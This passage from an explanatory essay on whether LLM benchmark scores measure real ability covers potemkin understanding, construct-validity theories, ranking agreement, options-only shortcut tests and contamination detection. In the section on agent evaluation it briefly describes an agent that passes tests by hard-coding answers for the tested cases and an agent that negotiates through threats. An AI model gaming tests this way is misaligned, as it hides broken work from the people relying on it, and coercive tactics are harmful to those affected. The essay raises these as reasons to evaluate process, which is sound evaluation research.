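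### Why exams made for people do not settle the matter

One response to these problems is to give LLMs the exams people already trust. If students can't pass a physics exam without understanding physics, perhaps models can't either. Mancoridis and colleagues set out the assumption behind this argument.

Exams can't cover every question about a subject. They work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and examiners can choose questions that expose those misunderstandings. An exam is like a diagnostic test set, except that it is designed to catch the mistakes people make.

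The paper formalizes this using the concept of a haiku, which it defines as a three-line poem with 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Let *X* be the set of all relevant texts, including possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function *f* that assigns 1 to each text considered valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. The set *F*ₕ contains every interpretation that people may hold, including misunderstandings.

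A *keystone set* is a smallest set of texts that only a person with the correct interpretation would judge all correctly. In symbols, if *f* belongs to *F*ₕ and agrees with *f*\* on every text in the keystone set, then *f* = *f*\*. The table below illustrates this with three texts. Of the three mistaken interpretations, 5-8-5 comes from the paper and the other two are invented.

| Interpretation | The definition "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
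|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person who thinks any three-line poem is a haiku | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hypothetical LLM | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose people hold only the first three interpretations. The definition is then a keystone by itself, because everyone who accepts it has the correct interpretation. The 5-7-5 poem is not a keystone by itself, because the person who accepts any three-line poem also classifies it correctly.

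The LLM accepts the correct definition and so passes the test, but it also accepts the 5-8-5 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the false-fronted Potemkin villages. The model agrees with *f*\* on the keystone set but not everywhere. Each text it misjudges, such as the 5-8-5 poem, is a *potemkin*.

Let *F*ₗ be the set of interpretations that LLMs may hold. The paper's main result is that keystones are a valid test of LLMs if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ. It is also enough for every interpretation an LLM may hold to be one that people may hold, because the keystone set already rules out the incorrect ones among those. But to check even this weaker condition, evaluators would need to know how LLMs misunderstand a concept, and for most benchmarks they don't.

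Fodor makes the same point about FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Its creators wrote that the problems demand deep understanding and creative insight. Fodor argues that this may be true for people, but that whether it is true for LLMs is a separate question, especially as the benchmark grades only the final answer.

Fodor also cites GPQA as a sign that LLMs and humans use different methods. Human experts did twice as well as non-experts on its easier questions and four times as well on its hardest ones, but LLMs scored about the same on both. This is weak evidence, because the wider gap doesn't show that the experts themselves found the hardest questions harder.

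### An experiment to find potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether LLMs interpret concepts in ways that people do not by looking for models that could define a concept but not use it. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each one and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to classify examples of the concepts, generate new examples that met set conditions, and edit examples.

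The "potemkin rate" is the failure rate on these tasks for concepts that the model had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Reported rate | Answers actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

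Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification rate. Those questions had two possible answers, so a model that guessed would be wrong half the time, and its doubled rate would be 1. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) applies the same correction to accuracy, so a score of 98% on a two-way choice becomes (0.98 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.96 of the possible improvement over guessing. The models classified 72.5% of cases correctly, which the formula converts to 0.45, leaving a failure rate of 0.55. Because of this correction, classification has the highest reported rate even though it has the smallest share of wrong answers. Another version of the paper by Mancoridis and colleagues gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the rates for the seven models are unchanged and average 0.55.

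In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed a poem by pairing "soft" with "out", and when asked, it recognised that the two words do not rhyme.

Another test measured how often models contradicted themselves. Each of nine models produced examples and non-examples of the concepts, then judged its own work in a separate query. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.03. GPT-4o's answers therefore depended partly on whether it was producing examples or judging them, so its errors on these concepts can't all come from one consistent but mistaken interpretation.

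### How strong the evidence is

Under the formal definition, one misjudged text makes *f* differ from *f*\*, so a poet who once miscounts a syllable would not count as understanding haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed this by requiring correct classifications as well as a correct definition before counting a concept as passed. They then checked whether the model could answer ten more questions about the concept, and the stricter entry test improved the results only modestly. But a person who got each question right 95% of the time would have only about a 60% chance of answering all ten correctly.

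People also recite definitions they cannot apply. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, makes this objection and points out that the experiment had no human comparison group. Without one, the failure rates can't show that the models' misunderstandings differ from people's. In the haiku table, a student who had memorised the definition but judged poems by how they looked could give the same answers as the hypothetical LLM, in which case the definition would fail as a keystone for people too.

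The post's author objects that doubling inflates the rates, but mistakenly halves the generation and editing rates too. He or she still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, and accepts the results as some evidence that LLMs generalise poorly. The researchers also give examples of errors they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they picked them by hand.

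Some failures may have had little to do with understanding the concept. One generation task required a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still get such a table wrong. The classification rates were highest for psychological biases, between 0.62 and 0.82, where the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists about a Reddit post. Experts may reasonably disagree about whether an anxious post shows "catastrophizing". But the models also did poorly on game theory, where the researchers could check answers with a program. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in that field.

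All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the rates may be much lower now. In Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck dismisses similar criticism from Apple researchers as the result of a quirk in now-obsolete models. Other researchers in the article accept that negative findings may not apply to the newest models. Lower failure rates would weaken the experimental evidence, but researchers would still need to check that a human exam is valid for LLMs.

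The closest results from 2026 use different tests. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, older models such as o3-mini were much better at recognising a correct proof than at explaining what was wrong with a flawed one. Some stronger models did both almost equally well, so gaps between related skills may shrink as models improve.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that people and LLMs, including frontier models, associate with abstract concepts. The models' answers differed from people's, and changing the prompt and the models' training did not close the gap. A model could associate different properties with a concept and still apply it correctly, so the difference is only indirect evidence that LLMs misunderstand concepts in ways people do not.

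## Deciding what the score is supposed to show

Many uses of a benchmark score don't require knowing how the model reached its answers. Someone choosing a model for a quiz app needs less evidence than a researcher who wants to show that the model understands what it reads. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the score is supposed to show before deciding what else to check.

The table below lists five claims that people might base on the invented model's 84%, roughly from weakest to strongest.

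| Claim | Example | Evidence needed besides the score | Does the evaluator need to know the strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar items | The model will correctly answer about 84% of further questions from the same writers and source | No leaked items, and a large, fair sample | No, beyond ruling out leaked answers |
| Ranking | It reads better than a model that scored 80% | The same order on other reading tests | Not if the order holds on tests close to the intended use |
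| Usefulness in real work | It can answer customers' questions about their insurance policies | Results on a sample of those questions | Not while the work stays the same |
| General capability | It understands written passages | Results on varied tests, including some where shortcuts fail | Enough to rule out shortcuts |
| Use of a particular method | It works out its answers from the passage | Tests on which rival strategies give different results | Yes |

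### Whether rankings carry over

Hardt bases his case for benchmarks on how they rank models. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he notes that image models ranked in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the far larger ImageNet. Researchers then made ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the order was the same again. Engineers could find out which design was better without any theory of how the networks recognised images.

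The ImageNot experiment trained every model design on the same data. LLMs have different training data, and Hardt warns that a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that such differences in preparation could explain why one family of models seems superior to another. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

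*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 76% of pairs in the same order and 24% in opposite orders, on average. The average was only slightly higher among benchmarks of similar skills, at 0.54 for language understanding and 0.55 for mathematics.

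The researchers then trained every model on the same practice examples from a benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. The average tau rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs the same way on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement in agreement between two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, using a method that needs no practice examples.

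Unequal preparation therefore seems to cause much of the disagreement, at least among small models. The 61 models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters (adjustable connections). With a range that wide, many pairs of models are easy to rank, so rankings of closely matched models may agree less.

Equal preparation also means that the new ranking shows which model does best after practice, whereas many users want to know which does best as released. Practice doesn't remove shortcuts either. If the practice examples contain the same option cue as the test, every model can learn it, much as BERT learned its overlap heuristic from MNLI. Because the rankings agreed across 24 benchmarks, the quirks of one dataset are unlikely to explain the whole order. But most of those benchmarks were multiple-choice, so cues common to that format could still contribute.

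When LLMs are tested as released, their ranking on one benchmark only moderately predicts their ranking on another. Suppose the invented model with 84% uses the option cue and a competitor with 80% answers from the passages. On new texts without the cue, the competitor would score much higher.

Hardt points out that when many benchmarks are combined into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order of the leaders. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks, B beats A on a third, and the overall ranking uses each model's average place. A leads with places of 1, 1 and 2, against 2, 2 and 1 for B. Now add two models that do badly on the first two tasks but beat A, though not B, on the third. A's places become 1, 1 and 4, and B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

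### Usefulness in real work

An employer may give applicants a test with blocks. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) observe in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that the employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but that the score may predict an outcome the employer does care about. If the score correlates with a separate measure of that outcome, psychologists say the test has *criterion validity*. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, applies the idea to someone who picks an LLM to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. That person should first check whether reasoning scores correlate with skill at filling in tax forms.

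An insurer could do the same with the invented reading benchmark. It might take 20 models, compare their reading scores with their accuracy on 300 real customer questions, and find that the two rise together. The reading score would then help it choose among those models, whatever strategies they used. But the correlation might not hold for a new model. If all 20 models read the passages and the new one relies on option cues, its reading score will mislead the insurer. The insurer can avoid this problem by testing the new model on the customer questions.

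Even accuracy on real questions may not be enough to choose a model. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that officials should use scores on WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts, to choose a forecasting model only if the scores reflect the consequences of the decisions officials will base on the forecasts. An insurer might choose a model that is right 80% of the time and makes harmless mistakes over one that is right 84% of the time but sometimes tells customers they have cover when they don't.

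The best argument for judging models by usefulness alone is that it avoids disputes about what "understanding" means, but the evidence then covers only the work the evaluator has sampled. Cronbach and Meehl make this point about counsellors, who often have to predict how a person will behave in situations where nobody has checked the test's accuracy. They therefore rely on a general attribute, such as anxiety, and on what psychologists know about it. People who describe an LLM as "good at reasoning" are usually making the same kind of prediction.

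### Three accounts of construct validity

Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), doubt that any benchmark can support claims of general ability. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. When the Muppet Grover opens its last door, labelled "Everything Else", he finds himself outside. A benchmark is likewise finite and comes from particular sources. Every school exam has the same limits, so a claim about wider ability depends on evidence that links the test questions to that ability.

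Construct validity concerns that link. A *construct* is an attribute, such as anxiety or reading ability, that researchers cannot observe directly but assume test results reflect. Freiesleben compares three accounts of what makes a test of a construct valid.

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a *nomological network*, a set of expected relations to other attributes and to things people can observe. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits anxiety and makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

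For the invented benchmark, an evaluator would expect models with high scores to do well at summarising passages and answering open-ended questions about them. A model that scored 84% by using cues in the answer options but wrote useless summaries would not meet that expectation.

**A justified argument from score to use.** For Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who adopt this account for machine learning, write the argument as *M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*. The measured performance *M* of a set of models *F*, together with assumptions *A*, supports an inference *I*. They give four steps:

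1. Define the inference.
2. List the conditions it needs.
3. Gather evidence for and against those conditions.
4. Narrow the inference to fit the evidence.

An evaluator might start with the claim "the model understands written passages", assuming that nobody could answer the questions without reading the passages. If the evaluator then found that the longest option was usually correct, they would narrow the claim to "the model answers these writers' multiple-choice questions well".

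In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They want researchers to study how the attribute produces the score, rather than how it relates to other attributes. This account gives the plainest objection to treating the option-cue model's score as a measure of reading ability, because the score would stay the same however well or badly the model could read.

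### The case for the network, and its difficulties

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for current work on LLMs. His objection to the causal account is that nobody has shown what it would mean for an LLM to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than behave in ways people associate with reasoning. Research on the internal workings of models has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition. He argues that it would be too strict to stop talking about capabilities until researchers find more, because such talk helps people describe and predict what models do.

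Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane's argument-based account gives little help with deciding what "reasoning" means. He notes that even Kane accepts that claims about theoretical attributes usually need a nomological network. Freiesleben used the argument-based account in his earlier work with Zezulka, but for narrower matters such as weather forecasting, and he treats the approaches as potentially complementary.

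For reasoning, he suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. It places narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, with broad capabilities such as reasoning above them and a general factor at the top. Researchers would design a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check how it relates to other scores. In his example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

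Freiesleben quotes Borsboom's objection to this way of validating tests, that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben concedes that correlations do not prove a cause. But if a real attribute does cause the scores, the expected correlations should appear, so their absence would count against the test. Borsboom also doubts that a network can determine the meaning of most psychological terms. Freiesleben answers that networks for LLMs could be much richer, because it is easy to give an LLM dozens of tests but hard to give that many to the same people.

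Results that don't fit the network are harder to interpret, because either the benchmark or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. That is reasonable for now, but an evaluator who always blamed the benchmark could never discover that a theory of human abilities does not fit LLMs. Freiesleben accepts that the theory may need revision, but he starts with the human one because people will interpret "reasoning" in the human sense anyway.

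In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, keeping 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. If the groups measured different things, benchmarks within a group should rank models more alike than benchmarks from different groups. But the rankings from reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed about as well across the two groups as within them. One explanation is that a general ability drives both, which would fit the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Still, a high score on one of these reasoning benchmarks is poor evidence that a model is good at reasoning in particular.

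The marking method also mattered. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Most of the format effect came from the difference between benchmarks that use another LLM to judge the answers and those that don't. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like other refusal benchmarks. High correlations can therefore come from a shared format, and a network of tests that all have the same format would not reveal this.

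Individual benchmarks can also measure something unexpected. BBQ is a test of social bias. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A BBQ score is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model.

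### How benchmark designers justify their claims

*Measuring what Matters* reviews how benchmark designers deal with construct validity. The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an LLM, GPT-4o mini, screened out papers that did not seem to present a suitable benchmark. Experts then read the remaining 522 and kept 445. Altogether, 29 reviewers answered a standard set of questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its designers made.

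Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their items only from conveniently available data. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others of the same kind, which is the minimum needed to establish a network of relations.

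These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

The team made eight recommendations. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented reading benchmark.

| Recommendation | Applied to the invented benchmark |
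|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Say whether "reading" includes background knowledge, and score its parts separately |
| Measure only that | Check that models don't lose marks for replying "Option B" instead of "B" |
| Choose representative items | Sample stories, news and instructions, not just one website |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | If the passages come from an old exam, say so and compare the results |
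| Prepare for contamination | Keep some items secret and test for leaks |
| Use statistics to compare models | Publish a confidence interval with the 84% |
| Analyse the errors | See whether models fail when the right option is short |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Explain why four-option questions are evidence of reading outside exams |

The team also worked through a real example, GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They judged it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, although contamination had probably raised scores over time. They were less satisfied with it as a test of logical reasoning. Its designers had said that the difficulty came from both reading comprehension and reasoning, and the team recommended finding out how much each contributed.

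### When the claim is about the method

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators of AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions) should test how an agent reached its result as well as whether it succeeded. In one of their examples, two people negotiate the same discount for a client, one by listening and finding common ground and the other by making threats. In another, two agents submit bug fixes that pass all the tests, but one repairs the underlying fault while the other writes in special answers for the cases the tests cover.

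The same mismatch has occurred in real systems. Cherep and colleagues describe an experiment by Seyde and colleagues in which a controller that could only be fully on or fully off matched conventional controllers on standard benchmarks. On a physical robot, such abrupt switching could cause damage.

Let *M*(π) be the score of an agent that follows policy π, and let φ(π) be the property of interest, such as the agent's strategy. If two policies have the same *M* but different φ, then *M* does not identify φ. A behavioural test adds another measure, *B*, which must differ between policies whenever φ differs.

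The three invented models all score 84%, so we can't tell from the score which strategy each one uses. Two further scores distinguish them. A score on new items from the same writers separates the leaked-answers model from the other two, and a score on items from other texts without the option cue separates the option-cue model from the reading model.

*B* can still miss a strategy the evaluator has not considered. Another model might find the sentence that shares the most words with the question, then choose the option closest to that sentence. If this worked on most ordinary passages, the model could get the same pair of scores as the reading model. To distinguish the two models, the evaluator would need other items, perhaps with a misleading sentence that repeats the question's words.

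Cherep and colleagues regard competitive benchmarks as effective when the score identifies the property that matters, so they and Hardt disagree less than it might seem. Someone who only wants the better of two image classifiers can often rely on the ranking, but someone who will let an agent negotiate for clients needs to know whether it makes threats, because the threats themselves do harm. Cherep and colleagues add that an agent's process is often the best guide to what it will do when conditions change.

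Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, goes further and applies a similar standard to claims about capability, under which a benchmark fails if a system can pass it without the mechanism behind the capability. The invented reading benchmark fails this standard because the option-cue model scores 84%. That is a good reason not to infer understanding from that score alone, but applying the standard as a general rule requires researchers to know which mechanism reading comprehension needs. There may be more than one, and a model that reached sound conclusions about every kind of passage by an unfamiliar method would still be useful to almost anyone who needed passages read.

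Kalaitzidis says researchers should reject the proposal if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions as well as benchmarks designed around mechanisms do. By that standard, an evaluator who claims only a capability needs to distinguish between two strategies when they would lead to different results on the tasks the claim covers, while one who claims that the model uses a particular method has to distinguish between them even when the results would be the same.

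## Checking whether items can be answered without the ability tested

To claim that a model understands written passages, an evaluator needs evidence that the test items require understanding. Items don't require it if a program can pick the right answers by counting words, if a model does well without the passage, or if the answers were in the model's training data. Evaluators can check for all three, starting with word counting because it takes the least effort.

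### Predicting answers from words and word pairs

The sentence-only tests of 2018 found cues in inference datasets. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) looked for similar cues in 19 LLM benchmarks on subjects such as law, moral judgement, metaphor and spatial reasoning. Within each benchmark, every item had the same possible answers, such as "true" and "false", so particular words might predict particular answers.

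The researchers trained logistic regression classifiers, which give each word or pair of neighbouring words a weight and add up the weights to choose an answer. They also tried measures of readability and vocabulary, then tested the best classifier for each benchmark on held-out items. None of the classifiers could follow an argument or picture a scene, so any success had to come from surface features of the text.

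Because the benchmarks had between two and seven possible answers, the researchers reported Cohen's kappa instead of raw accuracy. Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over guessing a classifier achieves. On a two-option test with equally common answers, a kappa of 0.2 means 60% accuracy and a kappa of 0.6 means 80%.

Kappa exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks and was close to zero on some of the others. It exceeded 0.6 on two: SpaceNLI, which tests inferences about where things are, and Corporate Lobbying, where the task is to judge whether a proposed law matters to a company. LLM scores were spread over a similar range on predictable and unpredictable benchmarks, so the predictable ones were not simply the easy ones.

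To see whether LLMs used the same cues, Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on the items the classifier got right and the items it got wrong. They found moderate evidence that models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the first group, weaker evidence for two other model families, and slight or no evidence for the remaining five. The researchers call this evidence inconclusive because the items the classifier got right may also have been easier for a model using the intended ability. The models they tested were from the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 2.

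Many benchmarks have different options for each question, so a classifier can't just learn which words go with "true". In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small LLM, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Trained on options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (mostly exam questions) | 25% | 39% |
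| MMLU-Pro (MMLU with extra options written by an LLM) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate questions written with LLM help) | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag (a corrected subset of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% |

Two of these benchmarks were revisions meant to fix earlier versions. TruthfulQA cut its options from four to two after outside researchers showed that the right one was often the odd one out. GoldenSwag's options reveal the answer less than HellaSwag's do to a model prompted with them, but more to a model trained on them. Using LLMs to write items may make the problem worse. On a replica of MMLU written entirely by an LLM, the trained model scored 61%.

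These figures show how much information a model can be trained to extract from the options. Without training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro's options. It also has knowledge that a word counter lacks, so part of its success may come from recognising false statements.

### Withholding the question or the passage

A benchmark can pass the simplest checks and still contain clues that let a stronger model guess answers without seeing the questions. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 four-option questions for candidates for appeal judge in Ukraine. Always choosing the longest option scores 27.8%, and always choosing A scores 28.9%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% when shown only the options.

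One question asks what a child under 14 may legally do without an adult. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option is "perform various everyday transactions". Ukraine's Civil Code uses the word "minor", so a model that knows the code can choose correctly without seeing the question.

A model can score above 25% by favoring one answer position, without finding any clues in the options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on a subset of these questions, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was the right answer 29% of the time. To correct for such habits, Ovcharov multiplied the share of the model's answers at each position by the share of right answers there, and added the four products. For Llama, the total was 28.7%, which accounts for nearly all of its score.

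Now suppose that the model with 84% on the invented benchmark gets 430 of the 1,000 questions right from the options alone, and has no such habit. If it knows *k* answers and guesses the rest, then:

*k* + 0.25(1,000 − *k*) = 430
0.75*k* = 180
*k* = 240

By this estimate, the model got 240 answers from the options and guessed the other 190 correctly by luck. Exams that deduct a third of a mark for each wrong answer make the same correction, since 430 − 570/3 = 240. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) includes prompts that warn LLMs of this penalty and let them abstain.

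For a reading test, the evaluator should also restore the question and withhold only the passage. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, did this with RACE, a benchmark built from reading exams. Without the passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 96.3% to 67.4%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 86.6% to 47.1%. On QuALITY, which has questions about long articles, at least two of three models answered 49.7% of the questions correctly without the article. Independent random guessing would produce that result on 15.6% of the questions. The models may have relied on general knowledge, cues in the wording or memory of the articles, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

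Developers often respond by deleting items that models can answer without the ability tested. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long documents, dropped 190 of its 1,604 questions. Ovcharov tested how well such filtering works by showing Haiku 4.5 each set of options eight times in shuffled order and removing every item it got right at least five times. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, which is below chance because the filter had removed the items where the option it usually chose was correct.

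GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same filtered items without seeing the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. Of the 18 other models Ovcharov tested, four scored well above what their preference for certain answer positions could explain, while the rest scored within about three percentage points of it. Filtering against one model therefore doesn't protect a benchmark from a better one. The pattern also appears in open-ended questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents, *Hi-Q* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave the exact answer to 25.0% with no documents, against 13.1% for GPT-4o-mini.

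### Working out the missing question

In 2025, Balepur and colleagues found that some models, given only the answer options, inferred the missing question and then answered it. The researchers read 180 pieces of written reasoning by three LLMs on the science test ARC, half from right answers and half from wrong ones. When a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

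The models may have remembered some of these items, although none of the questions they guessed matched the original word for word. Reasoning significantly raised options-only accuracy in only 15 of 36 pairings of model and benchmark, and making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer added little.

Whether inferring the question counts as a legitimate method depends on what the test is for. A model that infers a science question and answers it from its knowledge of science has used much of the ability the test is meant to measure. In the invented item about the harbour town, a model might infer from "could no longer get there on a Saturday" that the question asks why some event moved. But it couldn't know the reason without the passage, so choosing the most detailed option would still be a shortcut.

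### Looking for leaked items

When developers publish their training data, evaluators can search it for the items or close paraphrases of them. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) explains that for closed models, evaluators have to look for signs of memorisation in the model's outputs or in the probabilities it assigns to words.

One way to check whether a model has memorized test items is to hide part of an item and ask the model to reproduce it. Ovcharov hid a wrong option, because examiners invent these and their exact wording can't be derived from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the hidden option almost word for word in 8.6% of 406 cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so both were probably trained on some of the questions. But when shown only the options, they did no better on those items than on the others. The uncertainty allowed for a difference of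 more than ten percentage points, so this result makes memorization a less likely explanation for their options-only accuracy but doesn't rule it out. Failure to reproduce the text would have been even weaker evidence against memorization, because a model may retain an answer without being able to recite the item.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes another method, which adds other items from the same benchmark to the prompt and measures how the model's confidence in the correct text changes. If the benchmark is new to the model, the added items tend to raise its confidence. If the model trained on the benchmark, they add no new information, and its confidence may fall. In the paper's experiments, this method separated training datasets from unseen ones almost perfectly.

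*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested this method and two others under more realistic conditions, on models that had been through several stages of post-training. None of the three methods could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a model had trained on. This matters because many benchmarks come with a training set that developers are free to use, and only exposure to the test set is a leak. Reasoning models are even harder to check. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that developers don't release the written reasoning they train on, so detectors can use only the questions and answers.

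An evaluator can estimate the effect of leaked items without proving that the model saw them. The evaluator asks the same writers for new, parallel items under the same instructions and compares the model's scores on the two sets. If the new items are equally hard, a drop in score estimates how much leaks raised the old score. The evaluator can check the difficulty by having people answer both sets.

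A small set of new questions can reveal only large leaks. If 200 new questions were added to the invented benchmark, the standard error on them would be about 2.6 percentage points for a model with 84% accuracy. Combined with the 1.2 points on the original 1,000 questions, this gives a standard error of about 2.8 points for the difference in accuracy. The evaluator could distinguish a drop from chance at the usual 95% level only if it exceeded about 5.6 points.

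New items can also contain cues to the answer, since the same writers may leave the same cues and an LLM may add its own, as it did in the MMLU replica. The partial-input tests therefore need repeating on the new set. *OKBench* (2025), which generates questions from recent news, did this with people, who chose the right answer 10% of the time before reading the article and every time afterwards.

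### BenchMarker

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these checks in a tool that uses LLMs as judges to look for three kinds of flaw in multiple-choice items.

To check for contamination, it searches Google for the question and its correct answer, then uses GPT-5 to check whether the item itself appears in the results. A page that contains only the relevant fact doesn't count.

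To detect shortcuts, BenchMarker has GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each try to answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. It flags the item if they choose the right option but the guessed question doesn't match the real one.

To find writing errors, LLM judges check questions against 19 rules that educators use for exams. The rules require, for example, one right answer, plausible wrong answers, and answer options that fit the question grammatically.

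The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with 8,042 human judgments. The table shows the best judge's results for each flaw on research benchmarks.

| Flaw | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 71% | 0.44 |
| Shortcuts | 82% | 0.61 |
| Writing errors | 82% | 0.53 |

When BenchMarker flagged an item as contaminated, people agreed 86% of the time, but it missed many items that people found online. It also agreed with people 86% of the time on writing errors in real student exams, but with a kappa of only 0.33. Errors were so rare in those exams that labeling every item error-free would have matched people's judgments 93% of the time. BenchMarker is therefore better suited to comparing whole benchmarks than to rejecting individual items.

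Balepur and colleagues then ran BenchMarker on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. They found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online, 45% of the MMLU items and 39% of the ARC items, but almost none of the HellaSwag items. Benchmarks taken from student exams had more items online, often on study sites, but fewer writing errors. In seven of the 12 benchmarks, at least 90% of items broke two or more rules, and in HellaSwag all of them did.

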